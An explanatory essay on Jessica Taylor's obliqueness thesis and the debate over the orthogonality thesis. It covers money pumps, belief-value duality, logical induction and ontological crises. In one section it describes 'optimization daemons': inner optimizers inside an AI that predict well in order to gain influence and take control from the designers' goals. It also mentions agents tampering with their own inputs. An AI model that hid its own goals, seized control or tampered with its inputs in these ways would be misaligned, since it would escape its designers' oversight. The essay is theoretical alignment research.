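# Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis and its challenge to the orthogonality thesis

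## What does the obliqueness thesis claim, and where did it come from?

The obliqueness thesis is a claim about how an agent's intelligence relates to its values. Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the safety of smarter-than-human AI, published it in September 2024. The thesis concerns whether a mind keeps its final goals, or values, as it becomes smarter. Final goals are things an agent wants for their own sake and not as a means to something else. A student who learns how dull legal work is may drop a plan to study law, because the plan was only a means to something else the student wanted. It is much less clear how learning affects final goals.

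Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis is that greater intelligence tends to change what an agent values but does not lead all agents to the same values. Taylor therefore rejects both the orthogonality thesis, a well-known view in AI safety that intelligence and values are independent, so that a mind of any ability could want nearly anything, and the opposite view that minds come to want the same thing as they grow more intelligent.

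### Bostrom's graph and Yudkowsky's paperclips

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle" go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island could still be intelligent in his sense. He allows for a few weak constraints, such as that a very simple mind may lack the memory to hold complex motives, and that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build.

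Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and final goals can exist. It does not settle what happens to one agent's goals as it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom argues separately that an agent has a reason to guard its present goals against change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them in the future. He allows that other reasons can outweigh this one. An agent might adopt keeping promises as a final goal so that others will trust it, or discard part of its goals if storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. Bostrom also observes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those values are. This observation is close to Taylor's worry, since an agent can guard its goals only if they already have definite content.

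*Orthogonality Thesis*, by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, divides the thesis into a weak and a strong form. Weak orthogonality is the claim that "there can exist arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal". Strong orthogonality is the claim that such an agent involves no extra difficulty or complication "above and beyond the computational tractability of that goal".

Yudkowsky explains the difference between the weak and strong forms with a story about aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People could do the job by estimating how many paperclips a given policy produces, then searching for a policy that produces a lot of them. Since those questions are tractable for someone who does it for the money, Yudkowsky reasons, they are also tractable for an agent that simply wants paperclips. The weak form claims that such an agent exists somewhere in the space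 of possible designs. The strong form adds that "the agent is as tractable as the goal", meaning that it need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything about itself. Intractable goals are not counterexamples, such as making a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe come out as zero, which nobody could do even if the aliens paid for it.

Yudkowsky also says that the strong form would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only with a defect that stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and if that defect made it less intelligent than an agent that made paperclips for pay. A defender could not explain this away by calling the goal intractable, because Yudkowsky counts only the difficulty of finding actions that achieve the goal in the outside world. If an agent had special trouble *continuing* to pursue some goals, that would be evidence against the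 strong form.

Taylor argues against this version rather than Bostrom's for two reasons. First, Bostrom's phrase "could in principle" is ambiguous. It may mean only that an agent with a given pairing of intelligence and goal exists in the mathematical sense, which is compatible with some pairings being far more natural and more likely than others. Second, Yudkowsky has already separated a weak claim from a strong one, so a critic who uses his wording is less likely to attack a straw man. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about ambiguity. It argues that the usual arguments establish that almost no pairing is impossible, and that "orthogonality" was a poor name for so weak a result.

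### The agent as a sum

To make strong orthogonality definite enough to attack, Taylor reads it as a statement about the length of computer code. Take the shortest program that produces an agent with a certain level of intelligence and a certain goal. On Taylor's reading, strong orthogonality implies that

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + constant.

The constant accounts for the code that combines a goal with a mind, and it is the same for every goal and mind. Taylor allows that an agent may need to be sufficiently intelligent to represent a sufficiently complex goal, but Yudkowsky's proviso about tractability already covers that case.

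Code length matters because it bears on likelihood. If someone wrote programs by flipping a coin for each bit, every additional bit would halve the chance of producing a particular program. Adding lengths therefore means multiplying chances, which is how the chances of statistically independent things combine. So saying that the lengths add is another way of saying that knowing how intelligent an agent is gives no clue to what it wants.

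The sum could be too high. Suppose the intelligence takes a million bits and the goal a thousand. If 400 of the goal's bits describe concepts that the mind already needs for thinking, the program can reuse them, and the whole agent is 400 bits shorter than the sum. The coin-flipper would then find it 2^400 times as often as independence predicts. Taylor's own example is a mind that builds algebraic structures and finds analogies between them and the world. Such a mind needs less extra code for goals that can be stated in terms of those structures than for other goals. The sum could also be too low. If an agent needs extra code to keep its goal, such as a patch that stops it from reflecting on paperclips, it is longer than the sum and correspondingly rarer.

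Taylor treats the cheap goals as a contradiction of strong orthogonality. That seems too quick. Yudkowsky's wording forbids a surcharge, and a discount is not a surcharge. He could agree that algebraic minds get algebraic goals at a reduced price and still maintain that a paperclip goal costs them nothing beyond its ordinary price. What the discount does refute is Taylor's equation, and with it any forecast that treats intelligence and values as statistically independent. For someone who wants to know what future AI systems will probably be like, that may be the more important casualty. (Even then code length is only a rough guide, since engineers do not find AI systems by flipping coins, and a training process has biases of its own.)

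### Diagonality and obliqueness

The rival view comes from the philosopher Nick Land, who described a "diagonal" between intelligence and goals. Taylor could not find an exact statement of this view in Land's writing, so she wrote one, the diagonality thesis: "Final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases."

Taylor briefly rejects this, arguing that the standard theories of ideal rationality leave too much open. Bayesianism specifies how an agent should revise its probabilities in light of evidence, but not which probabilities it should start from. If no test could ever bear on a proposition, the agent's starting probability for it is never corrected. The other theory is that of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM), whose axioms for consistent choice describe an expected utility maximizer, an agent that assigns probabilities to states of the world and numbers to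 outcomes, then picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. The axioms don't restrict which numbers the agent assigns, so two agents could satisfy both theories perfectly and still want different things forever.

This shows that the two theories do not force convergence. Something else might force it, and Taylor does not try to rule that out in detail, because she expected few of her readers to believe in diagonality. In the comments, Taylor added that something like a paperclip maximizer seems possible and coherent, and that anyone who makes a claim as strong as diagonality ought to justify it.

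Taylor's obliqueness thesis makes two claims. The first is that "the Diagonality Thesis and the Strong Orthogonality Thesis are false". The second is that agents "do not tend to factorize" into an orthogonal part that resembles values and a diagonal part that resembles beliefs; "rather, there are Oblique components that do not factorize neatly". Orthogonal parts are basically independent of intelligence, while diagonal parts converge to a point in the limit of intelligence. Oblique parts change as the agent gets smarter but do not all end up in the same place.

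In the second half of the thesis, Taylor denies that agents tend to divide into a belief part, which learning drives towards the truth in every agent, and a value part, which learning does not change. Without this claim, someone could accept that a whole agent changes in a mixed way and still defend orthogonality as a thesis about the value part. Taylor appeals, among other things, to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and to the way a growing understanding of the world changes the terms in which an agent can state its goals. Because the claim is only about how agents "tend" to be, a single specially built agent with a value part sealed off from learning would not refute it.

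The definition of obliqueness does not mention weak orthogonality. Taylor doubts weak orthogonality, but someone could accept obliqueness and still believe that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work) devoted to paperclips is possible. Taylor is not the only person to consider a view between the extremes. Yudkowsky reports, while cautioning that he may be misquoting, that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that only some tractable goals can remain stable when a powerful AI reflects on them.

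### How Taylor got there

Taylor studied computer science at Stanford as an undergraduate and master's student. MIRI's *July 2015 Newsletter* (2015) introduced Taylor as a new hire and a collaborator on a $227,212 grant to Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute, for algorithms that learn people's preferences from their often irrational behavior. The research that followed led directly to Taylor's later arguments. Taylor co-wrote the 2016 paper that introduced logical induction. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists a piece by Taylor on the dangers of powerful induction methods among the discussions that led MIRI to take up "subsystem alignment", the problem of keeping the parts of an AI from pursuing their own goals.

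Taylor had left MIRI by July 2017, as the institute announced (MIRI, 2017). Taylor later said this was partly because of a dislike of MIRI's security policies and a belief that advanced AI was further away than colleagues thought. The second reason is consistent with MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), which reports that senior staff had moved towards shorter timelines.

On 31 December 2023, nine months before the obliqueness thesis, Taylor published "A case for AI alignment being difficult", a qualified statement of Taylor's views at the time. Taylor presents the essay as a distillation of a model learned mainly from Yudkowsky and looks for a position near enough to his "to talk in the same language". Taylor also flags the essay's assumptions. For example, Taylor supposes that the human brain contains one or more approximate expected utility maximizers, and admits that this is "in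 some ways problematic" but adopts it to give a definite picture. Still, the conclusion describes the result as Taylor's own overall picture of alignment for highly capable systems.

Taylor's 2023 essay already contains some of the later view. Taylor denies diagonality there, writing that an AI designed without special care would not converge on human values. Taylor also writes that among minds close to the human design, capability and human-like values go together, because human values help people to function. For example, people with pain asymbolia register pain without minding it, and the loss of this value leaves them worse at coping with the world. Such a local correlation at least hints at obliqueness. The essay also describes an unsolved problem, which is how to translate a human goal into an AI's very different concepts.

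Taylor had adopted the supposition about the brain for convenience, and began to revise it in a long review of *Xenosystems*, a collection of Land's blog posts, published on 16 September 2024. The review concedes that the maximizers of the 2023 essay might stay fairly constant through a person's life, but argues that this constancy limits what they can have preferences about. An ancient part of the brain can hardly have preferences about how to arrange the stars into computers, when even representing the options takes a good deal of thought. In the next post, Taylor goes further and argues that brains look too messy to divide into beliefs and fixed values at all, and that perhaps human values, in the sense that alignment research requires, do not exist.

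Taylor's target also changed between the review and the later essay. The review rejects orthogonality as Bostrom states it, since agents approach VNM-style preferences only as they become very intelligent, and it rejects Land's diagonal because those preferences can still differ at the limit. But Taylor was "not convinced that Land has refuted Yudkowsky's relatively thought-out orthogonalist view", and saw no good reason to doubt that something close to a paperclip maximizer with a fixed goal is theoretically possible. "The Obliqueness Thesis", dated 19 September, argues directly against Yudkowsky's strong form of orthogonality without relying on Land. The two positions are consistent, since Taylor's arguments could succeed even if Land's fail.

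Taylor credits the name to "Tsvi", probably Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who, like Taylor, has worked at MIRI. In the discussion under the review, a commenter complained that only two positions had any following, that people must preserve their values exactly as they are or that they should do whatever increases intelligence. Taylor replied that this was the point of calling both the orthogonal and diagonal views wrong, and the commenter agreed that "obliqueness thesis" was a reasonable slogan.

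### Three degrees or sixty

Taylor describes the relationship between intelligence and values as an angle, with 0 degrees meaning diagonal and 90 meaning orthogonal. In the earlier review, Taylor suggested that the angle was somewhere in between, but wondered whether the metaphor had been stretched too far. In the post, Taylor roughly guesses that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off", or almost diagonal, but immediately admits that "it's unclear what question I am even guessing the answer to". Taylor leaves both the question and the answer as an open problem.

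The guess is odd given the rest of the post. Nearly all of Taylor's arguments are against orthogonality, and she briefly dismisses diagonality as a view that hardly anyone holds. If 3 degrees is right, diagonality is very nearly true, and the case for obliqueness over diagonality depends on that brief dismissal.

A commenter put the angle at "more like 60 degrees, not 3". Treating the angle as a statistical correlation would require a population of agents to sample and a numerical scale for their values, and neither Taylor nor the commenter proposes these. With both, the correlation would be the cosine of the angle, or about 0.999 for 3 degrees and 0.5 for 60. The commenter thought it far beyond present technical ability to work out how often different ways of building agents would lead to different final goals.

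## Can an agent's values be separated from its beliefs?

A stamp collector who learns which dealers are honest and which stamps are forgeries buys different stamps, but still wants a good collection as much as before. Taylor doubts that agents generally divide, or factorize, so neatly into beliefs and values. Four of Taylor's arguments for this come from decision theory and theoretical computer science.

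### Money pumps

Taylor points out that to maximize expected utility exactly, an agent must weigh every action against every state the world might be in, which no real computer can do in a complex environment. Agents of modest intelligence get by with bounded rationality, which means reasoning under limits of time, memory and computing power. They use shortcuts, and their preferences may not satisfy the VNM axioms. Taylor therefore thinks that defending orthogonality by giving every agent a utility function avoids the question, because it already assumes a very high level of intelligence.

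Very intelligent agents, however, have a reason to make their preferences consistent. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with an apple, a trader can sell it a cherry for the apple and a cent, then a banana for the cherry and a cent, then an apple for the banana and a cent. The agent has its apple back but is three cents poorer, and the trader can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent that gave each fruit a score and preferred higher scores would refuse at least one of these trades, because the apple cannot score higher than the banana, the banana higher than the cherry, and the cherry higher than the apple.

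Taylor concludes that the form of an agent's preferences depends on its intelligence. VNM preferences fit awkwardly with low intelligence, as do preferences far from VNM with high intelligence. Taylor takes this to refute strong orthogonality and to cast some doubt on the weak form, since badly inconsistent preferences might limit how intelligent an agent can be.

But the money pump argument gives no reason to prefer apples to bananas. A paperclip maximizer ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips in them, so no trader can money-pump it, and the same is true of a staple maximizer.

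It also doesn't clearly refute Yudkowsky's strong thesis, which is about agents that steer towards high values of some "outcome-scoring function". Aliens who pay a fixed amount for each outcome are ranking the outcomes, so no list of payments could reproduce the fruit cycle. Yudkowsky also excludes self-contradictory goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. In the comments on his page, a sceptic complained that such exclusions make the thesis slippery. If "goals" means those that our present understanding of intelligence hasn't ruled out, we may discover more restrictions later. If it means those that powerful agents can have, the thesis is true by definition. The reply was that excluding circular preferences changes nothing important, because a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer should both still be possible. That seems right about circular preferences,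 but it doesn't address restrictions we might discover later.

Taylor's argument is stronger as a claim about how a single agent changes over time. Suppose the fruit trader's victim becomes clever enough to notice the cycle in its preferences and decides to fix it. If it stops preferring cherries to apples, the apple becomes its favorite. If it stops preferring apples to bananas, the banana does, and if it stops preferring bananas to cherries, the cherry does. Consistency requires the agent to drop one of these preferences but doesn't determine which, so greater intelligence changes what the agent wants without making all such agents want the same thing. This is a small case of obliqueness. How much it matters depends on how inconsistent the agent's preferences were at the start, and an AI with consistent preferences would have nothing to fix. Even an agent with cyclic preferences could keep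 them and refuse the third trade once it recognized the cycle.

Low intelligence may also rule out some values. When a commenter asked why a limited agent's goals must be tractable, given that people want many things they cannot achieve, Taylor replied that tractability was Yudkowsky's framing and perhaps too narrow. Taylor had in mind cases such as animals whose brains are too simple for social life, which are unlikely to have the values of social animals, or animals that cannot do mathematics and so cannot care about mathematical beauty. These examples are convincing, but Bostrom had already allowed for them. Although they show that some values require intelligence, they give no reason why an intelligent agent could not have simple values.

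### Trading probability for utility

The coherence argument treats beliefs and values together, although the orthogonality thesis is only about values. Taylor justifies this by arguing that beliefs and values are dual, meaning that an agent's choices are compatible with many different pairings of the two.

The proof is short. Let P(w) be the probability that an agent gives to each possible world w, and let U(a, w) be the utility of taking action a in that world. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility,

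EU(a) = Σ P(w) U(a, w),

where the sum runs over all the worlds. Now pick any positive number f(w) for each world, and define a second agent by

P′(w) = P(w) f(w) / Z and U′(a, w) = U(a, w) / f(w).

Here Z is the sum of P(w) f(w) over all worlds, which makes the new probabilities add to one. When the second agent multiplies its probabilities by its utilities, each f(w) cancels, so its expected utility for each action a is EU(a) / Z. Since Z is the same positive number for every action, both agents rank the actions in the same order.

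For example, suppose a farmer must choose between two crops and thinks a wet year and a dry year are equally likely. A second farmer has f = 2 for the wet year and f = 1 for the dry year, so Z = 1.5.

| | Wet year | Dry year | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First farmer's probabilities | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Crop A | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Crop B | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Second farmer's probabilities | 2/3 | 1/3 | |
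| Crop A | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Crop B | 1 | 8 | 10/3 |

The second farmer thinks a wet year is twice as likely as a dry one but cares half as much about what happens in a wet year. Both farmers plant crop B, and a neighbor watching them could not tell which farmer was which.

Taylor credits the general idea to the alignment researcher Abram Demski, whose essay "Probability is Real, and Value is Complex" gives a geometric version. Demski draws each event as an arrow, with its probability on the horizontal axis and its probability times its expected utility on the vertical. Rotating all the arrows together mixes the two quantities but leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Demski credits the picture to Scott Garrabrant and traces the underlying observation to Vladimir Nesov in 2009 and, before that, to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's work on the logic of decision.

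Taylor's argument from duality starts with the premise that beliefs depend on intelligence, which hardly anyone disputes. If an agent's behavior does not settle where its beliefs end and its values begin, its values are unlikely to be independent of intelligence either. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the coherence argument, and I think the table shows one limitation, since the second farmer's utilities have to depend on the world.

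The second farmer values a ton of grain half as much in a wet year as in a dry one. If the neighbor knew that both farmers cared only about tons of grain, he could learn what each believed by offering a choice between a ton if the year is wet and a ton if it is dry. Similarly, there is no room for f if an agent's utility is simply the number of paperclips, whatever the world is like. Demski accepts that some axioms for rational choice, such as Leonard Savage's, make the rotation impossible, but he regards them as cheating. They may be cheating if behavior is all we have to go on, but we have more than behavior to go on when an AI's designers wrote its goal into the code.

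Taylor also finds duality in Yudkowsky's story of the aliens who pay for paperclips. The people in the story have ordinary values and an unusual belief, and they act much as a paperclip maximizer would. Taylor moves the payment to the far future, perhaps to another universe, so that the belief works more like a final goal than a plan to get paid. Taylor accepts that people with this belief would want a lot of paperclips, but points out that the story replaces a strange value with a strange belief, so anyone it persuades has relied on duality. More intelligent people would also revise the belief, including their views about which aliens were honest, what the aliens would reward, and how many paperclips a given policy would produce.

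Taylor is right that the story swaps a value for a belief, but Yudkowsky's comparison needs much less than full duality. It works as long as a worker paid to make paperclips and an agent that simply wants them face the same planning problem, even if they react differently to news about the aliens. A paid worker who discovers that the aliens are frauds will stop making paperclips, but a paperclip maximizer has no reason to stop because it never relied on the aliens.

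A further difficulty appears when the farmers hear a forecast that is three times as likely before a wet year as before a dry one. The first farmer's probabilities become 3/4 and 1/4, and crop A now beats crop B by 4.5 to 3.5. The second farmer's become 6/7 and 1/7, and crop A wins by 18/7 to 2. Both switch to crop A because the evidence multiplies their odds by the same factor and f never changes. Duality therefore moves the agent's starting probabilities between beliefs and values, and an ideal Bayesian never revises those, but only combines them with evidence. Yudkowsky likewise notes that, by default, all Bayesian priors are equally stable when an agent reflects on them.

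So a defender of orthogonality could count an agent's starting probabilities as part of its values, alongside its utilities, and count everything that evidence changes as part of its beliefs. Taylor foresees this reply and doubts that beliefs can be divided this way. They can be for an ideal Bayesian, so Taylor's case depends on whether they also can be for a reasoner with limited computing power.

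### A market in mathematical statements

Standard probability theory cannot describe such a reasoner, because it leaves no room for doubt about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, an agent cannot be less sure of a conclusion than of the statement it follows from, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating it.

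Their alternative works like a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability that the statement is true. The traders are computer programs that run reasonably fast, and a theorem prover slowly adds to the list of proved statements. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing claims of the form "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, for digits too distant to calculate quickly. A trader could keep selling these shares for 30 cents each and paying out about 10 cents on average. To avoid this, the reasoner has to settle on a price near 10 cents, long before anyone calculates the digits.

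*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) shows that each price approaches a limit, since a price that swung back and forth forever would let a trader buy low and sell high without end. The limits are consistent with one another, and the prices of statements that the theory can prove approach a dollar. But Gödel showed that any consistent theory of arithmetic whose axioms a program can list leaves some statements undecidable, meaning the theory can neither prove nor disprove them. The prices of these statements approach limits strictly between zero and a dollar, and two logical inductors can reach different limits. Taylor counts this as evidence against diagonality, because unlimited thinking would not bring the two into agreement.

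These free prices change as the reasoner thinks, which is a problem for the otherwise natural idea of treating them as its values. Suppose a logical inductor prices X at 70 cents and Y at 40, where both are undecidable, and the theorem prover then proves that X implies Y. Y's price can no longer be lower than X's. The prices might meet at 40 cents, at 70, or somewhere in between, and the proof does not determine which. A designer also cannot simply set aside the undecidable statements as values and let the rest change, because it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable. Taylor adds that MIRI researchers tried for some time, without success, to reinterpret logical induction as Bayesian updating from a fixed prior, which would have restored the clean split between values and beliefs.

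A logical inductor's program does stay fixed, and together with the theorem prover it determines every price the inductor will ever set. A defender might offer this as an answer, but every deterministic program can be factored this way, so the factorization is not very useful. A useful value part would be one that designers could read or choose separately from the rest, and Taylor sees no evidence that logical inductors have one.

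To extend the argument from beliefs to values, Taylor imagines adding a new symbol to the mathematical language to stand for utility. As the logical inductor went on thinking, its judgments about the utility of different outcomes would become more consistent and more plausible as generalizations, so the meaning of the symbol would drift. This step depends heavily on how someone sets up the symbol. If no axiom says what utility is, we should expect drift, because the agent is in effect still working out what it wants. But if an axiom defines utility as the number of paperclips, further thought can only improve the agent's estimates of that number. Whether anyone could write such a definition for physical paperclips depends on the agent's ontology, its account of what kinds of things exist.

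Taylor also argues that an agent's beliefs would remain oblique even if its utility function were fixed. Two AIs might both want as many paperclips as possible and be deciding whether to build a factory that will run until a certain computer program halts. If no proof settles whether the program ever halts, one AI might put the chance that it does at 30 percent and the other at 60, and only the first might think the factory worth building. Anyone who wanted an AI to act as people would on reflection would have to worry about such differences in belief as well as about the AI's goal.

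A commenter objected that Yudkowsky's clause about tractability already covers these cases. The commenter argued that if an undecidable statement matters to a goal, then the question of how best to achieve the goal is undecidable too, which is a problem with the goal rather than with the agent. The commenter added that people can gather evidence short of proof about such statements and act on their best guess. Taylor replied that the commenter seemed to assume that either diagonality or strong orthogonality must be true, when the post argues against both. The commenter admitted misreading that part.

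Taylor's answer clarifies the purpose of the argument, but the point about tractability still stands. Logical induction gives no reason to think that wanting paperclips creates any difficulty for an agent beyond that of making them, so it does little against strong orthogonality. It does count against the idea that agents factorize, but it is only one example. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that their algorithm does not make decisions, uses its resources inefficiently and is "ultimately impractical". The algorithm shows that a serious theory of bounded reasoning can do without a fixed prior, but it doesn't establish whether real minds tend to work that way.

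### Daemons inside the search

Taylor's fourth argument is about what happens when someone builds an agent with separate parts for beliefs and values anyway. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* defines a daemon as an optimizer that emerges when another process optimizes a system very hard. Natural selection is the standard example. It selected for genes that copied themselves, and in one case this produced human brains, which pursue many things besides copying genes. (LessWrong's *mesa optimization* gives "optimization daemons" as an earlier name for what researchers now call mesa-optimizers.)

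The same could happen inside an AI's belief part. To predict the world well, it might search through a huge number of programs and rely on those that predict best. One of these programs might be an agent with its own goals that predicts accurately to gain influence over what the AI does. The designers' value part would still exist but no longer be in control. Taylor argues that naive designs have run into this problem often enough to suggest that any workable factorization would look very different from the obvious one.

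Taylor's post *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* explains how an AI could be vulnerable to a part of itself. If an AI wants a rocket that can reach Neptune, the easiest way to design one might be to simulate an alien civilization and ask its engineers. The aliens might supply a rocket that works but also carries robots that serve the aliens' goals. This danger arises when the AI can't observe everything the aliens know, since otherwise it could ignore their advice and choose the best design itself. Logical inductors have a version of this weakness, because a trader may work out a fact before the market does, and the market can then learn the fact only through the trader's bets. Taylor wrote that orthogonality would fail in an interesting way if simulating agents with other values were the most efficient way to learn some facts and there were no way to absorb their knowledge directly.

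This is a more direct threat to Yudkowsky's strong thesis than the other three arguments, because he counts any special difficulty in *continuing* to pursue a goal as evidence against it. But guarding against daemons may be about equally hard for every goal. In *maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*, Taylor compares daemons to cancer in whales. A cancer that took over a whale and lived as whales do would need defenses against cancer too, so cancer does not put whales at a disadvantage against rivals that live the same way. Likewise, a daemon that takes over an AI must protect itself from daemons of its own. Unless these takeovers go on forever, they end with an agent that can protect its goals, and nothing in the argument rules out that agent having a clean value part.

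But the defenses might take a lot of resources. Taylor imagines a society in which the world spends 10 percent more on guarding against nations, each nation spends 10 percent more on guarding against its cities, and so on down. If these increases compounded over ten levels, the total would be about 2.6 times as large. In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano suggested that sophisticated agents might then stop protecting themselves fully and accept some takeovers. They would end up serving a compromise among whatever values efficient daemons tend to have, with little room for values like ours. Christiano thought this was the most likely way for orthogonality to fail, but that the defenses were unlikely to take enough resources to make the problem unrecoverable.

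Other commenters doubted that capable agents would have the problem. One, replying to the obliqueness post, was confident that an AI could design an effective immune system against daemons, and would choose a vulnerable design only if it expected something close to its values to survive. Another pointed out that the human visual system does a lot of processing and never seems to attempt a takeover. *Open question*, an essay on whether the smallest circuit that performs a task can contain a daemon, gives a reason to think it can't. A daemon has to work out whether predicting well serves its goals, and a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just predict well. The essay leaves open whether this intuition can be proved.

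Taylor's evidence for daemons is also thinner than the phrase "enough experiences like this" suggests, because the cases in the post are mostly thought experiments about idealized algorithms. One of these algorithms, Solomonoff induction, predicts by weighing every possible program, which no computer can do. Such cases are a good reason to distrust a simple design with separate components for beliefs and values, but a weaker reason to think that a capable agent that knew about daemons and had a goal to protect could not keep the two separate.

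## Does understanding the world better change what an agent values?

Even if an agent keeps its values in a separate part, those values depend on concepts from its ontology, its account of what exists. A paperclip maximizer, for example, needs such concepts to define "paperclip". If it learns that its ontology is wrong, the definition may no longer refer to anything.

Taylor turns this into an argument against strong orthogonality. More intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies, and the most natural way to state a utility function is in terms of an ontology. Intelligence therefore correlates with goals, because it changes the ontology and the ontology shapes the goals. In Taylor's main example, evolution gave people desires for food and social acceptance long before anyone knew any physics, so it can hardly have framed those desires in terms of physics. Some people feel a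 kind of vertigo when they learn physics, and begin to suspect that free will and morality are fake. Taylor expects further changes of this kind, since physics still has known gaps, such as the one between quantum theory and relativity.

Whether a new theory changes an agent's values depends largely on how that theory relates to the old one. Someone who wants a warm room and then learns that heat is the motion of molecules can go on wanting 20 degrees, because the motion of the molecules fixes the temperature. This person just knows more about what that temperature involves. Taylor's argument requires cases in which the old theory does not fit so neatly into the new one.

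### Translating an old goal

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes such a case and tries to solve it. An agent taught classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent cannot plan until it works out what its goal now means.

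Designers can avoid the problem by defining the agent's goal in terms of its sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent thinks causes them. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the outside world, and an agent that cares only about its inputs may tamper with them.

De Blanc's alternative is to translate. Suppose a function φ turns each state of the new ontology into a state of the old one, and U is the old utility function. The agent can then value a new state s at

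U(φ(s)).

The agent works out what s would have been in the old ontology and looks up the old value. If φ gives probabilities for several old states, the agent averages their values, weighted by those probabilities.

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc uses simple models in which the world is in one of a few hidden states, each action moves it to another state, and the agent then observes something. With a good translation, the agent can use either model to make the other's predictions. To predict the effect of a step to the left in the new model, for instance, the agent could translate its position into the old model, predict the effect of the step there, and translate the result back. A computer program searches for the translations that bring these indirect predictions, and similar ones about what the agent will observe, as close as possible to the direct predictions in both directions.

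De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can step left or right, sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The table gives the best translation from ten runs, with rounded values. The last column, which is not from the paper, applies the same translation to an agent that wanted to stand in the second place from the left.

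| Place in the new corridor | Place in the old corridor | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still goes there. The agent that wanted the second place still likes that place best, but it now values standing in the middle half as much. It is hard to say whether that is correct, because the old goal did not cover corridors with a middle place. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and admits that it is computationally intractable for large ontologies. The search also settled on different translations depending on where it started, so the agent's new goal could depend partly on luck.

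### Two lamps

Taylor finds such solutions unsatisfying and doubts that a satisfactory one exists. Ideally the translation would be a homomorphism, a map that preserves all the structure of the old ontology, so that the new one only adds detail. The example of the molecules in the warm room comes close to this. But if the old ontology was wrong, the translation has to distort something to make the two fit, which Taylor calls a "warp". In reply to a commenter, Taylor gave two examples of a warp: learning that a house has more rooms than one believed, connected in different ways, and moving from Newton's physics to relativity.

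The following example is not Taylor's, but it shows what a warp can do to a goal. Suppose an agent that believes in Newtonian physics wants two lamps, one light-second apart, to flash simultaneously. According to Newton, two flashes either happen at the same time or they don't, and all observers agree about which. According to relativity, the answer depends on how the observer is moving. If the flashes are simultaneous for someone at rest relative to the lamps, then for an observer moving at speed v along the line between them, the time between the flashes is

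γvL/c², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²),

L is the distance between the lamps and c is the speed of light. At 0.6c, γ is 1.25, and the flashes are 1.25 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.75 seconds apart.

Once the agent learns relativity, it has to decide whose clocks to use. It could use its own or those of someone at rest relative to the lamps. It could also settle for flashes so close in time that light from one could not reach the other lamp before it flashed, a condition all observers can agree on. Any of these would be a reasonable successor to the old goal, but they would require different actions on a fast spaceship. The old goal didn't specify which to choose because the agent didn't know it had to.

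This fits obliqueness well, since learning forces the agent to revise its goal but does not determine how. Still, the revision is usually tiny. If the lamps are a kilometer apart and the agent is in an airliner, the two sets of clocks disagree by about three trillionths of a second. The agent would notice the difference only where Newton's physics fails badly, although a superintelligence might well operate in those conditions.

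The lamps are less clearly a problem for strong orthogonality. An engineer who knows relativity could build an agent that wants the flashes to be simultaneous for someone at rest relative to the lamps, and this agent would have no crisis. A defender could also imagine Yudkowsky's aliens paying for simultaneous flashes. A worker who learned relativity would have to find out what the aliens were paying for, so the ambiguity seems to be in the goal rather than the agent.

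But the worker can ask the aliens, whereas an agent that wants simultaneous flashes for their own sake has nobody to ask. This looks like a special difficulty in continuing to pursue a goal, and Yudkowsky accepts that kind of difficulty as evidence against the strong thesis. The difficulty also varies by goal. An agent that wants only certain sensory inputs doesn't face it, but Taylor suggests that paperclips are most natural as a goal at around human intelligence and become less natural as an agent's ontology improves.

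### Unsolved or unsolvable?

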